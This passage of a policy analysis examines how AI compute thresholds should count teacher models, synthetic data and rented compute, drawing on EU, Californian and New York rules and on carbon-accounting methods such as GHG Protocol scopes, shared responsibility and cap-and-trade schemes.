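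The open-resource exemption is broader than the EU's in one respect: it covers reused weights that anyone can download. The European Commission exempts the generation of public synthetic data, but its rule on reused weights makes no exception for open models. Suppose a developer uses 10^24 operations to further train an open model that was trained with 9.6 × 10^25. Under the EU guidelines, the modified model's cumulative compute is 9.7 × 10^25, although the modification is too small to make the developer its provider. Under the open-resource exemption, the developer counts only 10^24. Casper and colleagues recognise that a small addition to a very capable model can change it substantially, and suggest that regulators may want a separate threshold for further work on open models that already exceed the main one.

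### American state laws and a draft treaty

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. The definition does not mention teacher models, synthetic data or purchased data, so on a plain reading the student's total is 9 × 10^23.

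Counting the teacher in full would not bring the student under the rule here, because the student's total would be 9.8 × 10^25 operations, just short of the 10^26 threshold. If the teacher had trained on 45 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion, its own training would have taken 1.08 × 10^26 operations, and a rule that included teachers would have covered the student too.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered distillation. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute. A model distilled from a frontier model also qualified if its own compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, so the June text is a useful example of drafting but not a guide to the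 law now in force.

The New York clause avoids most of the difficulties of adding a teacher's operations to a student's. The student's developer needs to know only whether the teacher is a frontier model, and nobody has to divide the teacher's training among its users. The clause would not have covered the student in the running example, because the teacher is slightly too small and the student's training costs too little, about $1.25 million at $2 per chip-hour and the same chip speed as before. This cost floor exempts small projects, but it also exempts small students of very large teachers.

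The same question arises in draft treaties that would cap training compute at much lower levels. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft international agreement in November 2025 that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. The student's own training would fall just below that limit, but including the compute used to generate its synthetic text would put the total 70% above it. If a treaty's definition of training compute were unclear about synthetic data, a developer in this position might not know whether its training run would break the treaty.

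### Whether anyone can trace generated data

The main practical objection to counting generation is that developers cannot always connect generated data to the final training mix. Erben and colleagues give several reasons. A developer may generate ten or a hundred answers for each one it keeps, so the finished dataset does not show how much compute went into it. The data may also come from many sources. UltraFeedback, a collection of rated model answers, draws on 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. Auditors may be unable to tell which parts of a dataset are synthetic, let alone which model wrote them. A dataset can also outlast the project that produced it and be used to train models nobody had planned at the time.

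The European Commission addressed part of this objection in its draft guidelines. It acknowledged that a provider that buys synthetic data, or generates it with someone else's model, may not know how many outputs the seller or operator rejected, and it allowed such providers to use reasonable estimates if they documented their method. The final guidelines instead allow any provider to use any method it believes to be accurate within 30%, but it must record its assumptions and the uncertainty.

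A 30% margin of error may be too strict for purchased data. Suppose the student's developer knows only that the seller kept between half and one-twentieth of the tokens it generated. Generation then took between 1.6 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^25 operations, and no single estimate is within 30% of both. The developer could in good faith place the student above or below the systemic-risk threshold. To comply with the standard, it would need the seller's rejection rate, or at least a credible upper limit on it.

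Casper and colleagues propose another answer, itemised reports. Developers would list each activity, such as data curation or fine-tuning, with its purpose, its use of open resources, the calculation behind the figure and the reasons for any estimate or exemption. An auditor could then challenge a single doubtful entry instead of the whole total. They would also add a separate threshold for spending, because a developer that buys synthetic data may not know how much compute went into it but does know what it paid. Casper and colleagues accept that itemised reports would add to the regulatory burden and could expose sensitive information.

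The objection that compute is hard to trace is strong for old public datasets and for data bought from sellers that keep poor records. But a developer that generates its own text controls the machines and can log every token, including those it rejects, so the objection is weak in that case. A seller could keep the same log and supply the total with the dataset.

Erben and colleagues warn against treating companies that generate synthetic data in-house differently from those that acquire it. An exemption limited to untraceable data would give developers a reason to buy from suppliers that kept no records. A high default figure for undocumented data would remove that advantage. To address the related risk that a developer splits a project among several companies, Casper and colleagues treat formal partners as a single developer.

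### Owned and rented machines

None of these rules distinguishes owned from rented compute for the student's training run. The European Commission's hardware-based formula does not depend on who owns the chips. A company that has another firm develop a model for it and then places the model on the market is still the provider. When a model exceeds the threshold, the provider must report the model's total compute to the Commission to two significant figures and explain how it arrived at the estimate. Under the guidelines, the provider does not have to break the total down by owner.

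California's vetoed SB 1047 combined a compute threshold with a cost threshold of $100 million, and valued training at the average market price of cloud compute. A developer that owned its chips would therefore have calculated its costs as if it had rented them.

Ownership does affect the evidence for a compute total. Erben and colleagues note that the hardware-based method works only for hardware the developer directly controls, and is difficult to apply when a developer uses a closed model through someone else's servers. A ledger with separate lines for direct and rented compute would therefore help a regulator check a total, but under current rules it would not change which models exceed a threshold.

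The table below compares the rules. The direct and rented columns refer to the student's own training run. The totals assume that the developer trained the teacher privately in-house, kept all the generated text, and had no failed runs or recomputation. Each total excludes items that the rule does not mention.

| Rule | Direct | Rented | Generation of synthetic text | Teacher's training | Student's total |
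|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | 9 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI's convention | Yes | Yes | No | No | 9 × 10^23 |
| European Commission, test for systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the text is public | No | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Erben and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, if the text is reusable | No, unless teacher and student improve each other | 9 × 10^23 |
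| Casper and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the teacher is a free, open resource | 9.8 × 10^25 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | 9 × 10^23 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Not added, but a separate test covers students of frontier models | 9 × 10^23 |

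## Where the same compute is counted twice

The rules compared above each produce a total for one model. Regulators may also want totals for a company, a country or the whole industry, for instance to see how fast training compute is growing. Adding up the models' totals works if each covers only that model's own training, but counts some operations several times if the totals include teacher models.

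### What the GHG Protocol allows

The GHG Protocol rules out two companies counting the same emissions within Scope 1 or within Scope 2, but expects it elsewhere. The GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* calls this overlap "a natural feature of a value chain" and accepts it when companies report to stakeholders or track their own targets. But if a reduction earns credits or has a monetary value, the companies should, under the GHG Protocol, agree by contract which of them owns it.

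Even in Scope 1, the ban on overlap prevents double counting only if companies draw their boundaries the same way. Suppose two companies share a site that emits 100 tonnes. One owns 30% of it and uses the equity share approach, so it reports 30 tonnes. The other runs the site and uses the operational control approach, so it reports all 100. Both follow the Corporate Standard, yet their Scope 1 entries add up to 130 tonnes. Two developers that share a cluster could inflate the total for direct compute in the same way unless the regulator required both to use the same test of control.

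Scope 3 also combines emissions from different years in one figure. GHG Management Institute's *Myth busting* objects that companies report all of them under the year of the transaction that linked them to those emissions. In a compute ledger, the compute used to train a teacher model in 2024 could be counted as direct compute for that year and again as upstream compute for 2025 and 2026, as new student models learn from that teacher. The upstream total for 2026 would then be a poor measure of the computation done that year.

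Some economists defend double counting as an incentive. *Double Counting in Supply Chain Carbon Footprinting* (2013) models supply chains in which several firms can influence the same emissions. It finds that firms make the best effort only if the emissions allocated to them add up to more than the real total, even when a carbon tax equals the true cost to society. For example, suppose a tonne of emissions does $100 of harm, and a factory and its customer could each prevent one tonne for $60. If the tax charges each of them for half of every tonne, each would save only $50 by acting, so neither acts. If it charges each for the full tonne, each would save $100, so both act. This might justify double counting under a tax on training compute, but it does not help a regulator measure how much computation took place.

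### How far summed footprints exceed real emissions

*Shared producer and consumer responsibility* (Lenzen, Murray and colleagues, 2007) illustrates the problem with the ecological footprint of a jar of food, meaning the area of land needed to produce it. The sand mine uses 8 hectares, the glass maker 0.4, the container maker 0.2 and the food company 0.2, for a total of 8.8. If each company reports its own land plus all the land used upstream, they report 8, 8.4, 8.6 and 8.8 hectares, and the final consumer reports another 8.8. These figures add up to 42.6 hectares, nearly five times the land actually used.

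The sum of all companies' footprints depends on how many companies are in the supply chain. *On the Promise and Pitfalls of Optimizing Embodied Carbon* (2023) describes a toy economy that emits 400 kg of carbon dioxide, in which the last company's footprint alone is 400 kg because it includes the whole supply chain. Splitting one supplier into two would raise the sum without changing total emissions.

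An estimate from real companies is of similar size. MSCI's *Scope 3 Carbon Emissions* (2020) used data on roughly 12,000 companies to calculate how much an investor should scale down a portfolio's emissions to remove duplicates. The multiplier was about 0.205, which implies that the unadjusted sum was almost five times too high. The multiplier is a rough average for one large set of companies, and MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, had to estimate many of the underlying figures because only 18% of the companies in its broad global index reported any Scope 3 emissions at the time.

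Double counting can also make a total too low, when companies count the same deduction twice. *Catalyzing System-level Decarbonization* (2025) starts from the principle that all carbon footprints on a power grid should add up to the grid's emissions, and shows that market-based accounts satisfy it only if they use the correct residual mix. Suppose two customers each use 50 megawatt-hours from a grid that supplies equal amounts of wind and gas power, and the gas plant emits 40 tonnes. One customer buys certificates for all the wind power and reports zero. If the other uses the grid average of 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, it reports 20 tonnes, and half the emissions go unreported. If it uses the residual mix of 0.8 tonnes, which excludes the wind power already claimed, it reports all 40. A compute ledger that lets brokers subtract what they resell has a similar weakness, because two companies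 might subtract the same sale.

### Overlaps between compute accounts

The simplest overlap occurs when a cloud provider counts a training run as direct compute and its customer counts the same run as rented compute. If the run takes 6 × 10^24 operations, the two entries add up to 1.2 × 10^25, which looks like enough to train a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

A single developer can also count the same compute twice. Suppose it trains the teacher from the running example with 9.6 × 10^25 operations, then uses 1.7 × 10^24 to generate text and train the student. The student's lineage total, its own compute plus that of every earlier model and dataset behind it, is 9.77 × 10^25 operations, which is also the total the developer has performed. If the developer adds the teacher's total to the student's, it counts the teacher again and gets 1.94 × 10^26, almost twice the true figure.

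The overlap grows with the number of students. Suppose ten developers download the same teacher, and each uses it to generate a trillion tokens and train a student like the one in the example:

| | Operations performed | Lineage total |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 9.6 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| Each student | 1.7 × 10^24 | 9.77 × 10^25 |
| Ten students together | 1.7 × 10^25 | 9.77 × 10^26 |
| Teacher and ten students | 1.13 × 10^26 | 1.07 × 10^27 |

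The sum of the lineage totals is about 9.5 times the number of operations performed. That ratio would be about 2 with one student and 37 with a hundred. A fixed multiplier like MSCI's would not work for compute, because the correction depends on how many students each teacher has.

Even a multiplier calculated for this exact case would correct only the sum, not the figures for individual models. Dividing every lineage total by 9.5 gives the teacher 1.01 × 10^25 operations and each student 1.03 × 10^25, so the very large teacher appears about equal to each of its ten small students. With a hundred students, the teacher's figure would fall to 2.6 × 10^24, although nothing about its training had changed.

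Compute totals can also overlap across a series of models if each learns from the one before. Suppose each of five generations uses 10^25 operations of its own. Their lineage totals run from 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 and add up to 1.5 × 10^26, three times the operations performed. But if each generation uses ten times as much compute as the last, the sum is only about 11% too high, because earlier models add little to each total. The overlap is worst when small models learn from large ones, which is how developers commonly use distillation.

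### Two routes to the same teacher

A single model's lineage total can also count the same operations twice. Suppose the teacher's text is used to train an intermediate model that specialises in mathematics, and a final student learns from both the teacher and the intermediate model. The intermediate model and the final student each use 1.7 × 10^24 operations of their own, including generating the text they learn from.

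The teacher's compute is counted twice if each developer adds its model's own compute to the reported totals of the models it learned from directly. The intermediate model's total is correct, at 1.7 × 10^24 plus 9.6 × 10^25, or 9.77 × 10^25. The final student learned from both the teacher and the intermediate model, so its total is 1.7 × 10^24 plus 9.6 × 10^25 plus 9.77 × 10^25, or 1.95 × 10^26. That total includes the teacher's compute once directly and once through the intermediate model.

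Matrix algebra shows what the rule does in general. Let f be a row of numbers that gives each model's own compute. Let A be the supply matrix, a table with a 1 wherever the model in that row directly supplied the model in that column, and a 0 everywhere else. The rule states that the row of totals, x, equals f + xA. Moving xA to the other side gives x(I − A) = f, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The totals are therefore:

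x = f × (I − A)^-1

This inverse equals I + A + A^2 + A^3 and so on. The entries of A^2 count the routes of two steps between each pair of models, those of A^3 count the routes of three steps, and the inverse adds up all of them. In the example it is:

| Compute of | In teacher's total | In intermediate model's total | In final student's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Intermediate model | 0 | 1 | 1 |
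| Final student | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 2 in the top row is the error, and it can grow quickly. If every new generation learns from all earlier ones, the number of routes from the first model doubles with each generation after the second, so the first model is counted eight times in the fifth model's total and 256 times in the tenth's.

The formula fails if two models are trained on each other's outputs, as they may be in codistillation. Each is then the other's ancestor, so the routes between them loop endlessly and I − A has no inverse. A ledger could avoid this by dividing both training runs into stages, so that each stage learns only from earlier ones.

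Counting each ancestor once removes the error within one model's total. In the table, this means replacing the 2 with a 1. The final student's lineage total then becomes 9.94 × 10^25 operations, the amount that went into the three models. The correction could decide a legal case, because it moves the total from above a threshold of 10^26 to below it.

Counting each ancestor once does not make totals safe to add across models. The teacher's row, at the top, still has three ones, so the sum of all three lineage totals counts the teacher three times. In the ten-student case, the teacher's row has eleven ones, one for the teacher itself and one for each student. Each student has only one route to the teacher, so counting ancestors once changes nothing there.

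Economists use the same formula for carbon footprints and get a correct total. In *Under the hood of a carbon footprint calculator* (2025), F is each industry's emissions per unit of output, T is each industry's output, and A is now how much each industry buys from the others per unit of its own output. The footprint of one unit of each product is F × (I − A)^-1. Consumers receive the output that industries do not use themselves, which is (I − A) × T. Multiplying the two cancels I − A and leaves F × T, the emissions of the whole economy.

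This proof needs two conditions that compute lineages don't meet. First, it adds up only the footprints of what final consumers buy, whereas a compute ledger would have an entry for every model. Second, it assumes that industries divide their output among their customers. If a steelworks sends 60% of its steel to one factory and 40% to another, their shares add up to 100%, however many routes the steel takes. A teacher model doesn't have to be divided this way, because ten developers can each use all of it.

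### Separate columns, run identifiers and consolidation

The GHG Protocol handles double counting by keeping the scopes separate. In the ten-student case, if every developer uses its own cluster, the direct column lists 9.6 × 10^25 for the teacher and 1.7 × 10^24 for each student, which add up to the true total of 1.13 × 10^26. The upstream column lists the teacher's 9.6 × 10^25 ten times, or 9.6 × 10^26 in all, so the regulator does not total it. This separation is very easy to introduce, and it also works for rented compute as long as cloud providers report what they run.

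Dropping the upstream column would take even less work but would hide what companies outsource, as in the DHL case. EDHEC Climate Institute cites a 2021 comparison in which Apple's Scope 1 and 2 emissions per dollar of revenue were about 1/200 of Samsung Electronics', because Apple had outsourced all its manufacturing. With Scope 3 included, the gap fell to a low two-digit percentage.

Separate columns do not show whether ten upstream entries refer to one teacher or to ten different teachers of the same size. The entries would be identical, although developers would have performed 8.6 × 10^26 more operations in the second case. To distinguish the two cases, the regulator could give a unique identifier to each training run and each run that generates synthetic data. Developers would register the operations in each run and the identifiers of the runs it drew on directly. Software could then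 trace every run that contributed to a model, or to any group of models, and add up the operations, counting each run once. For the teacher and its ten students together, the total would be 1.13 × 10^26.

Identifiers would also help with confidentiality. A student model's developer would need only the teacher model's identifier, and the regulator could look up the teacher's operations without disclosing them.

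The hard part is getting everyone to use the same identifier for the same run. If the teacher model's developer is abroad and has not registered it, the developers of two student models may register it under different names. A digital fingerprint of the weights file would identify exact copies, but changing a single parameter would change the fingerprint. Customers of a closed model may know only its product name, and the provider can replace the model without changing the name.

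A parent company that publishes accounts for its whole group cancels sales between its subsidiaries, so the group's revenue includes only sales to outsiders. An AI company that owns both a teacher model and its students could remove its own double counting the same way, by cancelling the upstream entries that match its direct or rented compute. The developer whose two lineage totals added up to 1.94 × 10^26 would then report 9.77 × 10^25.

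Generation Investment Management's *Listed Companies and Climate Warming Emissions* applies a similar idea to the stock market. The firm started with the Scope 1 emissions of listed companies and added only the Scope 2 and 3 emissions it could attribute to them without risk of double counting. It arrived at 22.0 to 23.1 billion tonnes a year, or 38% to 40% of global emissions. A compute regulator could start with all the runs that developers report directly and add upstream runs only where the teacher's developer does not report. If the teacher in the ten-student case came from a foreign company outside the scheme, the regulator would add its 9.6 × 10^25 operations once, but it would still need to know that all ten students had used the same teacher.

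The same principle can give a footprint for a group of industries that buy from one another. Economists solved the double-counting problem long ago with the total flow and hypothetical extraction methods, according to the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Slicing the Economy to Identify Supply-Chain Impacts*. Hypothetical extraction removes the whole group from a model of the economy and measures how far total emissions fall, so each tonne is counted only once. Koslowski, Rasul and a co-author showed that these methods are mathematically identical to the one industrial ecologists had developed independently.

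### Sharing operations between producers and consumers

Lenzen and colleagues describe a trade-off that also applies to compute. Strictly, an account can do only two of three things at once: give every producer a figure, cover the whole supply chain in each figure, and add up to the true total. Lineage totals give every developer a figure that covers its whole supply chain, but they count shared compute more than once, so their sum exceeds the true total. Direct compute gives every developer a figure and adds up to the true total, but leaves out the rest of the supply chain. Assigning all compute to final users would cover the supply chain and add up correctly, but would leave developers with nothing to report.

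Gallego and Lenzen, in *A consistent input-output formulation of shared producer and consumer responsibility*, proposed a compromise in which each company keeps part of the impact it causes or receives from suppliers and passes the rest on to its customers. In matrix form, this means multiplying each entry of A by the share that the supplier passes on. The results add up to the true total for any shares between 0 and 1. If every company keeps everything, the account covers only direct impacts, and if every company passes everything on, final consumers carry the full footprint.

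The original paper left the size of the shares open. Lenzen and colleagues first try an even split and then one based on value added, the difference between what a company earns from its product and what it pays for its inputs. Applied to the jar of food, the two methods give:

| | Own land (hectares) | Even split | Share of value added | Split by value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand mine | 8 | 4 | 50% | 4 |
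| Glass maker | 0.4 | 2.2 | 50% | 2.2 |
| Container maker | 0.2 | 1.2 | 60% | 1.44 |
| Food company | 0.2 | 0.7 | 64% | 0.74 |
| Final consumer | 0 | 0.7 | – | 0.42 |
| Total | 8.8 | 8.8 | | 8.8 |

Under an even split, the teacher's developer keeps 4.8 × 10^25 operations and passes 4.8 × 10^24 to the developer of each of the ten students. Each student's developer adds its own 1.7 × 10^24, keeps half of the sum (3.25 × 10^24), and passes the other half to its users. All the entries add up to 1.13 × 10^26.

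An even split rewards companies for adding intermediaries. If an intermediary who uses no land resells the food, the consumer's share falls from 0.7 hectares to 0.35. In the compute example, a shell company between the teacher's developer and the students' developers would keep 2.4 × 10^25 operations, and each student's entry would fall from 3.25 × 10^24 to 2.05 × 10^24.

Splitting by value added prevents this, because an agent that adds no value keeps no share, but it makes the compute account depend on prices. Suppose the teacher's developer spends $100 million on inputs and sells the teacher's outputs for $500 million. It adds 80% of the value, so it keeps 80% of the teacher's operations and passes 1.9 × 10^24 to each of the ten students. If it charges only $125 million, it keeps 20% and passes 7.7 × 10^24 to each. A company that sells to its own subsidiaries could therefore set the price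 to get the split it wanted. The formula also fails if the developer gives the weights away, because it divides by revenue, which is then zero.

Temurshoev and Miller, in *Distance-based shared responsibility*, suggest basing the shares on an industry's average distance along the supply chain instead. This would avoid the problem with prices, but a shell company would probably still affect the result by lengthening the chain.

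When Lenzen and colleagues tested shared responsibility with Australian organisations, one that already reported all its upstream emissions worried that a sudden drop in its figures would look suspicious. Others argued that nobody should mix producers' and consumers' footprints, since they are the same number seen from two sides. This objection is stronger for compute. Readers can't tell from a student model's shared figure of 3.25 × 10^24 operations how many its developer performed or how large its teacher was, but separate columns would show both.

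### Passing on a balance at each sale

Robert Kaplan and Karthik Ramanna would replace Scope 3. In *Accounting for Climate Change*, they call it the "fatal flaw" of emissions reporting, because a company can hardly estimate emissions from many tiers of suppliers and customers. Under their E-liability method, each company measures only its direct emissions and adds the emissions balance its suppliers pass on with the goods it buys. When it sells a product, it passes the product's balance on to the buyer, much as a manufacturer adds the cost of parts to the cost of a car. The Niskanen Center, a US think tank, explains that every emission then belongs to one entity at a time.

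The E-liability Institute argues that counting the same emissions several times gives organisations little incentive to understand and reduce the total. But according to Trellis, Janet Ranganathan of WRI, a lead author of the GHG Protocol, considers double counting in Scope 3 useful because it encourages companies to work with suppliers and customers to reduce emissions.

Critics also doubt that the method would work in practice. GHG Management Institute's *E-liabilities* acknowledges that it would spare companies much estimation, but calls it "brittle" because each company depends on every company upstream of it to take part. The method also requires boundaries that do not overlap, and companies might draw theirs to leave some emissions out. Compute could be left out too if a cluster on an operating lease falls outside both the lessee's and the lessor's boundaries, as Appendix F can allow,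 since neither company would then create a balance for the operations run on it.

A more serious difficulty for compute is that developers can sell the same model outputs to any number of customers. Quantis, a sustainability consultancy, gives the example of a cocoa supplier with a low-emission product, which cannot credit the same reduction to two customers at once. But the developer of a teacher model can sell the same trillion tokens to ten customers or a thousand, and has to decide how much of its compute balance to assign to each sale.

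If the developer passes the full 9.6 × 10^25 to the first buyer, the other nine students carry none of it, although they were trained from the same teacher. If it passes the full amount to all ten, its own balance falls to minus 8.6 × 10^26. The industry's total would still be correct, but only because this negative entry offsets the duplicates. The developer could instead assume ten customers and attach 9.6 × 10^24 to each sale, but an eleventh customer would then receive nothing unless the developer reduced the balances it had already passed on. If it publishes the weights for free, it has no sales to record and may never learn how many students there are.

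The E-liability method also loses information that a compute regulator would want. *A commentary on E-liability* (Brander and Gatzweiler, 2024) concludes that much of the method is not new and that its new elements reduce what companies disclose, especially about downstream emissions. A mill no longer has the flour it sells, but a developer keeps its model after selling access to it. If the developer passed its whole compute balance on to customers, it would show a balance of zero, yet it would still have a teacher model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations and could use it to train more student models.

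## Which boundary fits which kind of compute cap

The GHG Protocol's scopes are meant for reporting, and a company that reports high emissions breaks no rule. A compute cap would be binding, so schemes that limit or price emissions by law are better precedents. Most of these use cap and trade, in which the regulator issues a limited number of allowances and every company in the scheme must hand in one for each tonne assigned to it. The schemes differ in how they assign tonnes to companies.

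### How binding schemes assign emissions

The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), launched in 2005, counts only direct emissions, at the site that releases them. A steelworks hands in allowances for its furnaces, and the power station hands in allowances for the electricity it sells to the steelworks. Each tonne needs exactly one allowance, so no tonne is counted twice. The steelworks still has a reason to save electricity, because the power station can raise its prices to cover the cost of its allowances.

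That depends on power prices being free to rise. In South Korea they were not, and retail prices stayed the same from November 2013 to at least June 2016, although the country's emissions trading scheme began in January 2015. *Covering Indirect Emissions Mitigates Market Power in Carbon Markets* (2016), a study from the Korea Energy Economics Institute, gives this as the reason Korea also makes large electricity users hand in allowances. The rule is still in force, and ICAP's *Korea Emissions Trading System (K-ETS)*, a profile by an international forum of governments with carbon markets, lists 813 companies that are responsible for both their direct emissions and those from the electricity and heat they buy.

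Korea requires two allowances for each tonne emitted in generating electricity, one from the power company and one from its customer. Suppose factories release 60 tonnes from their own furnaces and use electricity that causes another 40. Together, the factories and the power company need 140 allowances for 100 tonnes of emissions. To cut emissions to 70 tonnes, the government has to issue 98 allowances, assuming that the mix of furnace and electricity emissions stays the same. If the mix changes, the cap no longer fixes the number of tonnes. A factory that avoids one tonne by saving electricity frees two allowances, which would let furnaces elsewhere release two tonnes.

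*Covering Indirect Emissions Mitigates Market Power in Carbon Markets* acknowledges this kind of problem and notes that power companies can profit from their customers' savings without doing anything themselves. But it also finds that counting electricity users spreads the allowances over more companies, which makes the market significantly less concentrated. Asia Business Daily's *Emission Trading System, Renewable Energy Incentives Should Be Given Excluding Scope 2* reports that the Korean chamber of commerce complains its members now pay twice, through higher power prices and through the trading scheme. If power prices have started to include the cost of carbon, the original case for the second allowance is weaker.

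Tokyo puts the obligation on users alone. Its scheme covers about 1,200 large buildings and factories, according to ICAP's *Japan*, and caps the emissions from the fuel, heat and electricity each one consumes. Since April 2025 it has calculated electricity emissions from the power each building contracts for, instead of using fixed factors. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government reports that emissions in fiscal 2024 were 31% below the base year. How much of the fall the scheme caused is disputed. In *The Impact of the Tokyo Emissions Trading Scheme on Office Buildings*, Arimura and Abe describe the rival explanation that emissions fell because power prices rose after the 2011 earthquake.

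China has regulated emissions from electricity both where it is generated and where it is used. ICAP's *Compare ETS* shows that the regional pilot schemes in Hubei and Shanghai cover electricity and heat use, including that of large data centres. Power plants were also in these pilots until they began moving to the national market in 2019. A large Hubei data centre is now responsible in the pilot for emissions from the electricity it uses, while the power station is responsible for the same emissions in the national market. Nobody adds the two entries together, because the markets are separate.

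China's national carbon market has moved towards counting only direct emissions. In 2024 the environment ministry proposed to stop counting emissions from the electricity and heat that power plants buy, which made up less than 0.1% of the sector's total, according to ICAP's *China releases draft allocation plan for power sector for 2023 and 2024*. *Changes of China's National ETS* (Zhou, 2025) explains that managing these emissions did little to reduce them and created a lot of work for companies and regulators. The plan for steel, cement and aluminium also leaves out purchased electricity and heat, as Climate Cooperation China reports. This is a large omission for aluminium, since S&P Global puts electricity at over 80% of the industry's emissions, but the power stations that supply the smelters from the grid still have to account for those emissions.

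None of this works for a power station outside the regulator's territory. California therefore charges imported electricity to the first deliverer, the company that brings it onto the state's grid. Each unit of power has one first deliverer, so later buyers owe nothing. But an out-of-state seller can assign its existing clean power to California and its coal power to everyone else. California prohibits this, but violations are hard to prove.

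The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) goes furthest upstream. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have had to account for the emissions released abroad in making them. For some products, this includes emissions from making specified inputs, such as the steel in a screw. Importers can deduct a carbon price already paid abroad so that they aren't charged twice, and the EU is withdrawing free allowances from its own producers of these goods so that they aren't compensated twice. If the foreign producer supplies no data, the importer must use a default figure.

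It is too early to measure the border levy's effects, but Coster, Di Giovanni and Mejean (2024) simulated them in *Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes*, using a model of French firms. In the model, a €100 carbon tax alone reduced French emissions modestly and pushed firms towards foreign suppliers. Adding a border levy reversed that shift and made the policy seven times as effective, but raised domestic prices further.

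### Whether companies move emissions out of a cap

A cap on direct emissions gives companies a reason to buy from others what they used to make themselves. The evidence is mixed on whether they do this on a large scale. If they do, a compute cap that doesn't count upstream compute would probably fail in the same way.

The best-documented contrary case is the early EU ETS. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) compared regulated French manufacturers with similar unregulated ones before and after the scheme began. The regulated firms cut their emissions by 14% in 2005–2007 and 16% in 2008–2012, with no detectable loss of output or jobs. They did not import more inputs or more carbon-intensive ones. They also did not replace their own fuel with purchased electricity, which would have moved emissions from Scope 1 to Scope 2. They seem to have invested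 in cleaner production instead.

But allowances were cheap for much of that time, so moving production may not have been worth the trouble. The price fell almost to zero in 2007 and was between €8 and €15 for most of the next five years. Coster and colleagues follow regulated products through the 2010s, when the policy became stricter, and find that the share France bought from outside the EU rose by 4.3 percentage points. Both findings can be right, because they cover different years and because a company that was never in the scheme can also switch to a foreign supplier when European steel becomes more expensive.

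In *Real effects of climate policy*, Bartram, Hou and Kim (2022) used plant-level data to show that companies short of finance shifted output and emissions from California to other states, where they already owned similar plants with spare capacity. Companies with easier access to finance did not shift. In an earlier version of the study, they reported that the constrained companies' total emissions rose.

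Trade data show larger effects. *Production Leakage* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that after a country introduced a carbon tax, its imports of carbon-intensive goods rose by 14.2%, and those from emerging markets with laxer rules rose by 39.4%. Duodu, who studied Swedish firms between 2005 and 2014, estimates that a 10% increase in imports of emission-intensive goods can make a firm's own production 5% cleaner but adds to emissions from transport. A Scope 1 account would record only the cleaner production.

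*Outsourcing Climate Change* (Dai, Duan and colleagues, 2022) compares the two scopes directly, using data on 1,557 US companies and their imports from 210 countries between 2006 and 2018. Companies with direct emissions one standard deviation higher had upstream emissions about 19% higher. That alone is weak evidence of outsourcing, since bigger companies tend to have more of both. Stronger evidence is that imports played a larger part in the relationship after unexpected political pressure, such as a narrow election win by an environmentally minded candidate, but not after placebo events. But most of these companies faced pressure over their emissions rather than a cap on them. In a revised abstract, Dai and colleagues write that avoiding regulation does not fully explain the outsourcing, and give more weight to managers putting their own interests first.

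Compute is probably easier to move than steelmaking. The Californian companies needed a plant with spare capacity in another state. A developer can order capacity in another country from the provider it already uses, or download a finished teacher model. Export controls and a shortage of chips make this harder. But the French result comes from years when allowances were cheap, so it is weak evidence that developers would not move compute under a cap that could stop their main product.

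The American study gives a reason to publish upstream figures even where no cap applies to them. Companies outsourced less when they had environmentally minded customers or large investors, and investors demanded a higher return from companies with high upstream emissions. Customers and investors can react this way only if somebody reports the figures.

### Three caps and the entries each one needs

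Lawmakers could cap the compute behind one model, the compute one developer uses in a year, or the compute used worldwide. The earlier case of one teacher and ten students can test all three caps. In this version, every developer, including the teacher's, rents its machines, and all the runs take place in one year. The limits in the table are invented. The first two rows show one student and its developer, and the last row totals the entries for all developers and cloud providers.

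| Cap | Direct only | Direct and rented | Direct, rented and upstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model: 10^25 | 0 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^25 |
| One developer: 5 × 10^25 a year | 0 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^25 |
| Worldwide: 2 × 10^26 a year | 1.13 × 10^26 | 2.26 × 10^26 | 1.19 × 10^27 |

Direct compute is useless for a ceiling on one model, because a developer that rents its compute would always report zero. Direct and rented compute together cover the operations that went into the student and its text. They total 1.7 × 10^24, well under the ceiling.

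Whether the student should pass depends on its teacher. The teacher took almost ten times the permitted compute, so nobody could lawfully have trained it under the same ceiling. If the ceiling covers everyone, every student's teachers are below it, and the upstream line matters much less. It still matters for teachers that were not held to the ceiling because they were trained before it existed, in a country without one, or in secret. The EU levy similarly applies to steel made outside the trading scheme, because the scheme already covers steel made inside it.

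Simply counting upstream compute toward the cap would create another problem, because the total grows with each generation. Suppose a lawful model was trained with 8 × 10^24 operations. A student that uses 1.7 × 10^24 of its own has a lineage total of 9.7 × 10^24 and passes. If that student then teaches another of the same size, the total rises to 1.14 × 10^25 and the developer has broken the cap, although each student's own training used far less compute than the cap allows. After enough generations, even a very small new model in that lineage would be illegal.

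A better fit is a ceiling on direct and rented compute, including the compute used to generate training text, with a separate test for student models whose teachers exceed the ceiling. The distillation clause that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had roughly this form, though it applied to a threshold rather than a ceiling. The test needs a minimum quantity of teacher-generated text, or a developer would fail it for having a few pages of the teacher's writing in its web data. Ten billion tokens might be a reasonable starting point for debate.

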